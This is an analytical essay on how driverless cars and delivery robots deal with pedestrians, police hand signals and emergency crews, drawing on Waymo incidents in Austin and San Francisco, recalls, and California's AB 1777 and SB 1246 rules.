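There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 survey in which 493 people in Australia were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones. But in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), people were more cautious about crossing in front of an automated car than their general trust in the technology would suggest. Neither result shows how people behave after a year around cars that always stop.

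### Waymo's more assertive driving

Companies can respond as well, by making their cars less accommodating. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's cars in San Francisco, once famous for their caution, had started changing lanes more boldly and moving off faster. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He thought this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

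On his way to the gym, Marc Schreiber used a crosswalk in front of a Waymo. The car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. He told Bindley that this surprised him, and he guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming.

In Millard-Ball's game this is a sensible move. A car can discourage people from stepping out without hitting anyone, as long as it makes them believe there is more than about a 2% chance that it will go first, for instance by creeping forward. But this will most discourage slow and nervous pedestrians, who were not the ones taking advantage.

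Schreiber's surprise also shows a problem with relying on movement as a signal that needs no teaching. People learn how a particular kind of car behaves, but a software update can change that behaviour across a whole fleet. Pedestrians aren't told and have to learn again. A company could avoid much of this by keeping a few behaviours fixed, such as waiting until the person in front has reached the kerb before moving off. This would delay passengers by a second or two.

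There is little sign so far that the new style injures pedestrians. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in pedestrian injuries has barely changed as its mileage has grown, and it would probably have shrunk if the new style had made the cars much more dangerous. But the injury figures don't include pedestrians who jump back from a moving car unhurt. Nobody has yet published a count of these near misses, and Bindley's evidence consists of a few people's accounts.

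### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots raise the same problem on the pavement, where pedestrians don't expect to negotiate with vehicles. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers spent two weeks walking beside such robots in two areas of Seoul and observed how the robots dealt with people, animals, sewer covers and uneven paving. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that companies present such robots as fully autonomous, even though they depend on passers-by making way.

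Most passers-by evidently understand a small robot well enough to walk around it, but some people can't get around it. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a main road when she found a delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed. The lights changed while she was still in the road. The university paused its trial of the robots after she complained.

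Ackerman had not misunderstood the robot, and training would not have made room for her wheelchair. The robot put her in danger by stopping on the ramp, though stopping is usually the cautious thing for a machine to do. A person standing there would have moved when she approached. A blind pedestrian has to know a robot is there before she can step around it, and she may not find out until her cane hits it.

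Although a single account can't show how common such encounters are, this one illustrates why average delay would be a poor measure of the burden. The average would hide one woman stuck in the path of traffic among a thousand people who each lost half a second. The robot's operator can prevent such cases by never letting the robot stop on a kerb ramp.

### A study that could settle the question

The best test would use ordinary streets and a robotaxi fleet whose displays engineers can switch on and off at random. The cars' cameras would record how long pedestrians waited after a car began to slow, how often they turned back and how often they had to jump out of the way. Roadside cameras would record the same behavior around cars with human drivers. Researchers would send a short video about the displays to a random half of nearby households, then continue the test for at least six months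 to see whether people learned without the video.

Such a study could easily measure waiting times. If they typically vary by about 3 seconds from person to person, detecting a difference of half a second takes roughly 600 crossings in each group, or several times that if the same people cross repeatedly. Injuries would be too rare to compare at Waymo's rate of one crash with an injured pedestrian per 39 million miles, so the researchers would have to count near misses instead.

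Cameras alone would miss some of the people who matter most, such as a blind woman who now avoids the street being filmed. The researchers would need to recruit and pay blind people, wheelchair users, older people and families with children, and go with them on their usual routes. They should also ask them which routes they have given up.

If people wait no longer for a driverless car without a display than for a human driver, pedestrians have nothing to learn and companies can leave the display off. If they wait longer at first but the gap closes within a few weeks, the burden is temporary. If the gap closes only with the display, or only in households that got the video, that would be a good argument for a shared standard and some public teaching. And if sighted people adapt but blind people still wait longer after six months, the company should pay for something they can use, such as an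 audible signal at the crossing.

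## Can automated vehicles follow the signals people already use?

Pedestrians gesture so rarely that a driverless car could usually ignore their gestures without causing a problem. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, cite an estimate that explicit signals occur in 2.7% of crossings. But when a police officer directs traffic at a junction or a firefighter clears a street, their hand signals replace the ordinary rules. As in the earlier cost example, whether software is a better use of money than training depends largely on how often cars get these signals wrong.

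### Six steps from a raised hand to a stopped car

Suppose an officer at a junction holds up her palm to an approaching driverless car while the traffic light behind her is green. The car has to get six things right.

To follow a police officer's signals, an automated vehicle has to find her among the pedestrians, parked vans and flashing lights. A van may hide her, or she may be sitting on a motorcycle, which software could classify as just another vehicle. Austin's police say the cars have particular trouble with signals from motorcycle officers, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

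Next, the car has to track her body. Software usually does this by estimating where her shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints are in each frame of video, producing a moving stick figure. The wrists and elbows convey most of the signal's meaning, but they are hard to track in the dark or at a distance.

The car also has to judge whether the person directing traffic has the authority to do so. It can look for a uniform, a reflective vest or a patrol car. It needs enough evidence to avoid obeying a prankster, but if it requires too much, it will ignore a detective in plain clothes.

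Classifying the gesture takes time, because a single frame of a raised arm could show an order to stop, a greeting or the middle of a wave. An order can also stay in force after the gesture ends. An officer who has stopped a line of cars may lower her arm and turn to the other road. The drivers behind her know they still have to wait, but a program that looks only at the last two seconds would miss the order.

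An automated car also has to work out whom a person directing traffic is addressing. Bossen and colleagues filmed an actor telling the driver in front of her to stop while waving other traffic past. If an automated car in that driver's position took the wave as meant for itself, it would drive into the passing traffic.

Finally, the car's software has to give the order priority over the traffic light and the map. The car may interpret the order correctly and still not follow it, because other parts of its software forbid crossing a red light or a painted line. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

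If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time and the failures were independent, the car would obey the officer only about 74% of the time. Real failures probably occur together, since darkness makes it harder both to find the officer and to see her wrists.

### What the recognition research measures

Most of the research covers only two of these steps, tracking the body and classifying the gesture. Programs now do both well on good video. In *RSC-GestureNet*, Li, Gao and Fu (2026) tested a program on video of eight Chinese traffic-police commands, such as stop, turn right and pull over. The program tracks 17 points on the body, gives less weight to points whose position is uncertain, and classifies the gesture from the latest 32 frames, or about two seconds. It doesn't use later frames, which a car on the road wouldn't have yet.

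The program was right 93.3% of the time. Always answering "no command" would have scored 56.6%, because the people in the videos were often not signalling. Officers also tend to hold a signal for a while, giving the program several chances to identify it. It gave the right answer within about 2.7 seconds of a change of command 98.8% of the time.

"Stop" was the hardest command to recognise. The program recognised it 91% of the time and mistook most of the rest for no command. When it reported a stop, it was wrong 19% of the time. A false stop usually delays the car by a few seconds, while a missed one could send it into a junction that an officer has closed. Li and colleagues had penalised the program in training for mistaking a stop for an order to move, and it rarely made that mistake. But when the program detects no command, the car will follow the traffic light and drive on if it is green.

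The program performed worse in poor light. On a scale that counts both missed and false detections, where 100 is perfect, it scored 92 on the full set of test videos and 81 on a smaller set that the researchers had artificially darkened. When it gave no answer in the most doubtful tenth of cases, its error rate in the rest was 3.2%, compared with 6.7% when it always answered. A car approaching a junction can handle a doubtful case by slowing down and looking again, but a car already blocking an ambulance cannot safely wait in this way.

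The videos are a weakness. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found only one public collection of police-gesture videos, which consists of 21 recordings of people imitating eight Chinese gestures, some of them indoors. Li's videos show the same eight commands, and nearly all have the same format, so they may be the same recordings. Either way, a high score on videos that clearly show one person signalling is weak evidence that a system could read a tired officer's signals at a wet junction at night.

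Pedestrians' gestures are less standardised than those of the police. In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) sorted 180 outdoor clips into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture", and their program classified 87% correctly. When it used only the body's position, not its speed, it got 83% right and had most trouble with "stop", because a hand raised to halt a car looks much like a hand raised to thank the driver. The researchers had cropped each clip to a single person and cut out the frames before and after the gesture, so they did not test whether the program could find a person or detect the start of a gesture.

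Another approach is to use vision-language models, general AI models that can describe pictures and video in words. In principle, they could interpret a gesture that no dataset contains. Bossen and colleagues tested three of them on eight short clips of one actor in front of a white wall. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 out of 1, while licensed drivers scored 0.70. These were small models from early 2025 or before, chosen because they could run without an internet connection, so current ones may do much better. Even the drivers, who read gestures on the road every day, made many mistakes when there was no street around the actor to show what the gesture was for.

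### Austin, 1 March 2026

At 1:58 a.m., Austin's emergency line received the first call about a shooting near a bar on West Sixth Street. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street with an ambulance behind it, according to the city's account in The Austin Chronicle.

The car was on its way to pick up a passenger. Waymo told reporters that the car had come to a blocked road and was trying to make a U-turn, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. A bystander's video shows it stopped sideways across the street while a woman pleads with it to go. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, a police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff and was in the driver's seat about half a minute later. He needed nearly another minute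 to switch off the automated driving and take the car to a parking garage. The whole episode lasted less than three minutes by Waymo's count, but by then the ambulance had gone another way.

A second blockage a few minutes later is better evidence about hand signals. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and they found four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. For several minutes, as the traffic light went through several cycles, police and firefighters signalled by hand for the cars to continue south. The cars moved only after the responders had contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

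City officials concluded that the first blockage, on Nueces Street, affected neither patient care nor the overall response. That is plausible, since the ambulance could reroute and other crews were already there. The police chief said officers and paramedics had responded within 57 seconds, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). But the officials' conclusion doesn't cover the effects of the queue at Guadalupe or the time that police and firefighters spent waving at cars.

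Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported before a public hearing on 29 April that Waymo had told the city council it would not attend. The company said it had answered the city's questions, had given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event, and planned to improve its emergency procedures. Because the overview is confidential, outsiders can't tell which of the six steps failed. Li's program needs a few seconds to recognise a command and the Waymos had minutes, so the problem was probably not in reading the gesture. The cars also don't seem to have simply followed the traffic light instead of the firefighters, since they would then presumably have left on the first green. They may have classified the way ahead as unsafe, or not treated the waving as an order to them.

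### What Austin's log can and can't tell

By the spring of 2026, Austin had logged 248 incidents with automated vehicles since 2023, including collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police directions. The total was 230 in early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

The city relies on what people submit and doesn't independently verify the reports. The total covers several companies and can't be converted into a failure rate, because it isn't set against miles driven or signals given, and the log leaves out cars that obey hand signals. The total could be too high, because some reports may be mistaken, or too low, because an officer who gives up on waving at a car may not report it.

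Police Lieutenant William White made a more specific complaint at the April hearing. He said his department had noticed cars struggling with human traffic control since July 2023, and that they were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". WIRED, which obtained a recording of a private meeting in March, reported that he had told federal regulators there that the cars often failed to recognise or respond to hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told emergency crews. White deals mainly with encounters that have gone wrong, so his impression isn't a measurement either. But he also said he wanted the companies to succeed, and Waymo's later recall supports him on at least one point.

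Waymo replied in general terms that feedback from emergency crews had helped it improve and that it had trained more than 35,000 responders in person. But training a firefighter to signal to the car doesn't help if the car ignores the signal.

### Cars that stop and then go

Waymo's cars have passed American school buses that were displaying flashing red lights and a stop sign on an extended arm. These signals should be easy to follow, because there is no gesture to interpret and no doubt about authority. The Austin school district counted 19 such cases in the first months of the 2025 school year, and in one of them a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta reported six.

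The cars had often detected the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop, then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its arm. Waymo updated the software in November 2025, but the school district complained that the updates weren't working as intended and asked Waymo to stay off the roads at pickup and drop-off times. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, and most of the incidents that prompted it happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of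 that time.

Waymo's cars had the same fault with hand signals. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars because, after stopping for an officer's signal, they might not stay stopped and could enter the junction, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026). So the cars could recognise a stop signal at least some of the time, but they couldn't reliably tell when the order ended. With a school bus that is fairly simple, because the lights go off. An officer may end her order with a small wave or by walking away, and a passing truck may hide her as she does it.

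Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault with a software update in September. But the school bus update also reached every affected car, and the cars kept passing school buses. Police departments in several cities could test the new fix in an afternoon by directing Waymos through a closed junction and counting how many fail to move.

### "Stop, Waymo!"

In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding back to San Francisco in a Waymo when they reached highway construction that had closed the right lane. The car swerved through the traffic cones, sped up to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers. Highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted, "Stop, Waymo!" Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway by itself, according to The Star.

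Seven Waymos drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay area on 18 May alone, and cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs six times in April, according to The Washington Times (2026). The recall that followed gives two possible causes. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might have detected the cones and driven between them to get away from something else.

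Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and returned in late July. On 6 November, a Waymo in California met a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all traffic so that officers can clear debris. The Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars until the officers closed the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one as a newcomer to California. He was confused, but he guessed that a police car swerving with its lights on meant he shouldn't overtake, and he stayed behind it.

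This is the best evidence that following ordinary signals takes more than recognizing them. Hogan didn't know the signal but inferred what the officers wanted from what they were doing. No dataset of gestures would have helped him.

California has since banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company has suspended freeway driving nationwide. These were the recalls over signals and closures up to the start of December 2026:

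| Recall | What the cars did | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Set off too early from stopped school buses | Software update | More passings, and a federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Pause on freeways, then new software | Eleven entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now | Waymo is still working on a lasting fix |
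| November 2026 | Didn't stay stopped at an officer's signal | Software update, finished before the recall | Too early to tell |

In its filing, summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo reported that the eleven closed-lane entries caused no collisions or injuries. The company called the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, in a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), and again pointed to its crash record. It has also said that unusual incidents are becoming rarer relative to its growth. Both claims may be true, but neither is evidence that the cars follow signals reliably.

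### If a car obeys anyone who waves

The hardest objection is that anyone could stop a car that obeys whoever waves at it. A teenager could block traffic for fun, and a robber could stop a car to get at the passenger. Worse, someone could wave a car through a red light into cross traffic. So perhaps a car should obey only people it can identify, but then ordinary signals wouldn't be enough, and an officer would need a special device.

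Human drivers have the same doubt. They require more or less evidence depending on what the person wants them to do, and they don't ask for identification. Most will stop for anybody who steps out with a raised hand, because a needless stop does little harm and the person may be warning them about a crash, but very few will drive through a red light because someone in ordinary clothes waves them on.

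A car could follow the same rule. Let *C* be the harm from ignoring a genuine officer and *D* the harm from obeying an impostor. Obeying does less expected harm when the probability that the person is genuine is above *D*/(*C* + *D*). With invented values for *C* and *D*, this threshold differs greatly from one order to another.

| Order | Cost of ignoring an officer | Cost of obeying an impostor | Obey if the chance of a genuine officer is above |
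|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a minute | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Creep forward 20 metres to clear a lane | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Stay stopped for half an hour | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| Drive through a red light at normal speed | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

So a car should stop for almost anyone who signals it to, then identify that person while it waits. This gives pranksters little new power, because they can already stop a driverless car by standing in front of it.

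The robber is a more serious problem. A human driver who feels threatened can lock the doors and drive off when there is a gap, but a car that waits for further instructions leaves its passenger stuck. The passenger needs a way to tell the company's staff that something is wrong, and somebody has to answer, which nobody did for Slade until he was off the highway. Fleets are also more vulnerable than human drivers to repeated use of the same trick, because one that works on one Waymo will probably work on all of them until the company changes the software.

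Uniforms partly show who has the authority to direct traffic. But anyone can buy a reflective vest, so a car that followed directions from anyone wearing one would be too easy to fool. If it followed only people in police uniforms, it would ignore others with real authority, such as the city workers who direct traffic when the lights fail.

Context is much harder to fake than clothing. A teenager can get a vest, but not two fire engines, a row of flares and a line of drivers following his signals. Context helps less when an officer has just arrived alone on a motorcycle, because nothing around her backs up her signal. A driver who isn't sure about her will usually slow down and look at what she is protecting.

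A remote check can help when the car has time to stop, send its video to the company's staff and wait for an answer. But in March Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That may be plenty to deal with an occasional prankster, but far too few when an emergency confuses dozens of cars at once. Austin's police say they have waited up to three minutes to reach an agent. The agent also sees the same vest through the same cameras as the car, and would have to call the police to learn more.

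A three-minute check does little harm when an officer orders a car to stop, because the car is already doing what the officer wants. But when the order is to get out of an ambulance's way, the check holds up the ambulance, so the car should creep forward if the context suggests the order is real, and staff should check afterwards. At Sixth and Guadalupe, the evidence was about as strong as it gets. No impostor could have staged the scene, in which several police officers and firefighters gave the same signal while ambulances waited behind the cars.

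## Who has to act when an automated vehicle blocks an emergency?

The Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe didn't respond to waving, but they moved after a call to the company. This is the argument for emergency overrides, which work even when the software can't interpret the situation. An officer who takes the wheel doesn't need the software to pick her out of a crowd, recognize her hand signals or treat them as instructions.

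An override can also be quick. The officer who drove away the first Waymo in Austin took about a minute and a half. Jay Blazek Crossley, head of a non-profit that campaigns for safer transport, pointed out in The Texas Tribune that no such system existed four years earlier.

But even a quick override takes somebody away from the emergency. Suppose each override delays a crew by 90 seconds. If cars obeyed hand signals 74% of the time, as in the earlier six-step example, a crew that tried signals first would need the override in only 26% of cases, and its average delay would fall to about 23 seconds, plus the time spent waving. Overrides therefore work well as a backup for ordinary signals, but poorly as a replacement.

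### Reaching the company and moving the car

California's rules, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls the most comprehensive in the country, rely heavily on overrides. Legislators passed AB 1777 in 2024, after public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns about driverless cars. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV wrote the law into regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. The main emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

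Under these rules, the firefighter whose engine is stuck behind an empty taxi can reach the company by phoning a dedicated emergency line or speaking through a device on the car. Either way, the company has to connect her to a human operator within 30 seconds.

She then tells the operator what she needs. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the operator must be able to immobilise the car, let her move it, or make it move as she directs. The law sets no deadline for doing this, so an operator who answers in 20 seconds but takes ten minutes to move the taxi has still met the 30-second rule.

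If the taxi has manual controls, the firefighter can get in and drive it. The company must train police and firefighters to use the override system and give them access to it in an emergency. This part of the statute doesn't mention ambulance crews, so a paramedic stuck behind the taxi might have to rely on the remote operator or wait for a police officer, unless the company has given paramedics access too.

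Meanwhile, her department can stop other robotaxis from following the first one into the street by issuing an emergency geofence. An official sends the company a message giving the area, such as an address or intersection, and how long the order will last. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to that instruction, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes it as two minutes to clear the vehicles out. A taxi caught between a fire engine and a hose laid across the road may take much longer to leave.

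Cities also have to prepare. After an official notifies a company that they want to use geofences, the company has up to 30 business days to explain how to send them. A city that first gives notice during a fire may not be able to send one in time.

The rules are weaker for lorries. California began allowing driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds in April 2026. But AB 1777 exempts non-passenger commercial vehicles of that weight from its requirements for a voice link and access to manual controls, and leaves the DMV to decide what to require instead. A stalled lorry blocks more of the road than a taxi, and a firefighter is less likely to know how to drive it.

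### Yearly plans and police notices

Since 2018, companies have had to give California's emergency services a plan for dealing with their automated vehicles. The new regulations require more detail, including how to recognise a vehicle, approach it safely, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power and remove it from the road. Companies must now update these plans every year, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

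A yearly update keeps the instructions accurate, but it can also give firefighters more to learn from each company every year. Police in four cities with robotaxis told PERF, an American police research organisation, that companies have different vehicles and operating procedures. California's plans have to cover the same topics, but their procedures can still differ.

Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car, and the company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent because the car put people in danger. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The Assembly's paper says it is unclear how they could check that the company has forwarded the notice, and that no specific penalty follows. A human driver who gets a ticket has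 to pay it, and loses her licence if she gets too many.

The DMV does say that repeated or severe violations may lead to sanctions, up to the loss of a company's permit. Until 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do. In August 2023, after cars run by Waymo's rival Cruise had blocked emergency crews and hit a fire engine, the DMV had to get the company to agree to halve its fleet. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, operate for shorter hours or cover a smaller area.

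### Technicians and fines from 2028

These rules all let the firefighter reach someone, but existing law doesn't require the company to provide help at the scene, as Conklin (2026) complained on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. State Senator Dave Cortese wrote SB 1246 to change this. He said emergency crews needed "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail", according to his office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

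The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text. The bill's main addition is the "local incident technician", someone the company sends to the scene with the authority and ability to drive the car away or tow it. The company must dispatch one immediately when it learns that a car is stuck and obstructing traffic, or when an emergency official or a 911 centre asks for one. The DMV must publish guidelines on how soon technicians should arrive by the time the law takes effect.

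If a fault disables much of a fleet, the company must tell the affected cities where its cars are. The company must also acknowledge a geofence within two minutes. If a robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral so that a crew can push it, to move it as an official directs, or to switch it off.

Cities and counties can sue a company that breaks these rules and keep the penalties. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician or to warn a city about a fleetwide failure, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

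The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician, so if a crew first spends ten minutes waving and talking to the remote operator, the car can block the street for 40 minutes without exposing the company to this fine. Dispatchers would be wise to request a technician in their first call. The court may also consider circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control, a defence a company would surely raise after an earthquake.

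Opponents thought the early drafts were too rigid. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill dictated how companies should operate instead of what they should achieve. Its example was the bill's identical rules for remote drivers, who steer a car from a distance, and remote assistants, who only advise it. The final law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but exempts remote assistants from that rule. The exemption matters to Waymo because half of its remote agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios. Waymo says its staff who deal with police, collisions and towing are in the United States.

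Legislators also fixed two problems that the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) had found in a June draft. The draft allowed only contractors with at least 50 technicians, even though a small towing firm nearby might arrive sooner. The final version lets contractors use tow operators who already work for the police or the local transport department. The draft would also have made companies report faults that affected only a few cars, which might have given dispatchers too many messages to handle. Companies now have to report a fault only if it disables, or is likely to disable, a "substantial number" of cars.

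Texas relies more on the companies' own plans. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires a company to get state authorisation before it runs driverless vehicles commercially. The company must also have a plan that tells emergency crews how to contact its staff and remove a vehicle from the road. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so Austin can't set its own response time.

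### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The hardest test so far came before California's new rules took effect, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state's transport regulator, this worked for several hours. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars sat at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

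A small excess of requests can cause a long wait. Suppose 70 staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If 150 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After 55 minutes, 550 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help waits about four minutes, although demand is only 7% above capacity. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

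Waymo's filing gives very different numbers for that night from those in the testimony of Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, at a city hearing in March 2026. Landymore reports her testimony in *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
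| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars | Waymo |
| Over 60 | Stalled cars that people moved | Conklin |
| 2 | Cars that emergency crews moved themselves | Waymo |
| At least 4 | Intersections where police helped to get Waymos moved | Landymore |
| 31 | Dispatchers' calls to Waymo | California State Assembly |

These figures mostly agree, though they count different things. The 1,593 figure is the number of stops, which is about two per car. Waymo says the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. That leaves at most 63 that ended with someone retrieving the car, which fits Conklin's "over 60". The two cars that emergency crews moved are consistent with Carroll's four intersections, because her count includes places where the police called Waymo or a tow truck.

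None of the numbers measure how much the cars were in the way. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the flow of traffic. But a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove off would count among the 96%. The regulator asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo gave only the two-minute minimum.

One of the 31 calls spent 53 minutes on hold, which is probably the wait of "nearly an hour" that Carroll described. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself to demand that the cars leave the streets. A 53-minute wait would be more than a hundred times the limit under the rule that took effect in July.

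The blackout also undermines the assumption that software and trained crews fail independently. In the earlier cost example, overrides looked very reliable because the two rarely failed at the same time. But a blackout confuses the cars while also making officials call the company and keeping crews busy elsewhere. Smith adds that if the mobile networks had failed, remote staff couldn't have helped the cars at all. SB 1246 will require companies to have enough staff and communications capacity for their busiest moments, but it excuses slow answers when a wider network failure cuts off the cars. In such a failure, manual controls would be the only override left, and they would work only if crews could unlock the car and switch off the automated driving without the company's help.

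A geofence would probably have been the most useful of the new powers. Waymo's cars were handling junctions with dark traffic lights until late in the afternoon, so an order sent at two o'clock could have got most of them out while they could still leave. Waymo has since built an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark lights. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests from there.

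### When the cars have nowhere to go

Three days after the new emergency rules took effect, the jam after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymos in the Presidio, a large park, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A voice link or a steering wheel helps little in such a jam, because whoever takes control has no empty road to drive onto.

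A geofence could have helped only if the city had issued it before the crowd left, and the law probably would not have allowed that. AB 1777 defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", but the date of the fireworks is known in advance. Lurie seems to have seen this gap. He asked California's transport secretary for statewide standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

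A company can do more than the city in such cases, because it can take its cars off the road without waiting for an emergency. Waymo partly did this when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One Waymo still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Floods and power cuts are different problems, but a city can deal with two stranded cars much more easily than sixty.

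### "Default roadside assistance"

At the March hearing, Carroll said police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". At that month's private meeting with federal regulators, she also complained that some things that had improved were "backsliding", according to WIRED.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reports at least six emergencies in which responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic. One was a fire near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, where a Waymo got stuck trying to drive around stopped cars. Waymo's remote staff couldn't free it, and a highway patrol officer eventually drove it to safety. Six cases are very few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, but reporters could find only cases that had left some public trace, so the count can't be used to estimate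 how often this happens.

In response to Carroll's complaint, Waymo said that emergency crews had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it does "not seek to make it the default". It prefers its cars to get out of the lane by themselves, and it also has a roadside assistance team and round-the-clock incident managers. The blackout figures partly support the company. If people moved just over 60 cars that night and emergency crews moved only two, Waymo's staff and contractors presumably moved about thirty cars for every one the crews moved. But police also spent time calling tow trucks, and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

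Waymo also cites training in its defence. It says it has trained 35,000 responders at more than 150 agencies, and a representative told the San Francisco hearing that 1,000 people in the city had taken its online course. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, told the company, "you kind of still expect our first responders to do roadside assistance", only with better training.

Mahmood had a point. Someone who asks for a neighbour's spare key in case of fire hasn't agreed to look after the house. Training also costs the city money, even when the company provides the instructor. At two hours each and $60 an hour, as in the earlier example, training 35,000 people would have taken $4.2 million of paid time. Smith describes emergency crews in Austin and San Francisco as "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars, and thinks their contribution deserves more recognition.

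Overrides therefore shorten the time a firefighter spends stuck behind an automated taxi. But they also turn dealing with the taxi from a favour into part of her job, with a course to attend and a plan to reread every year.

### Who acts in the first half hour

A technician could take over much of this work, but only by arriving very quickly. If technicians average 15 miles an hour and have to reach any blocked street within three minutes, roughly the time it took to clear the first Waymo in Austin, each could cover a circle with a radius of three quarters of a mile, or about 1.8 square miles. San Francisco covers about 47 square miles, so it would need at least 27 technicians on duty around the clock, and more in practice because streets aren't straight and circles overlap. At $40 an hour, 27 technicians would cost about $9.5 million a year. If they had 30 minutes instead, they could reach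 nearly all of the city from a single depot in the middle.

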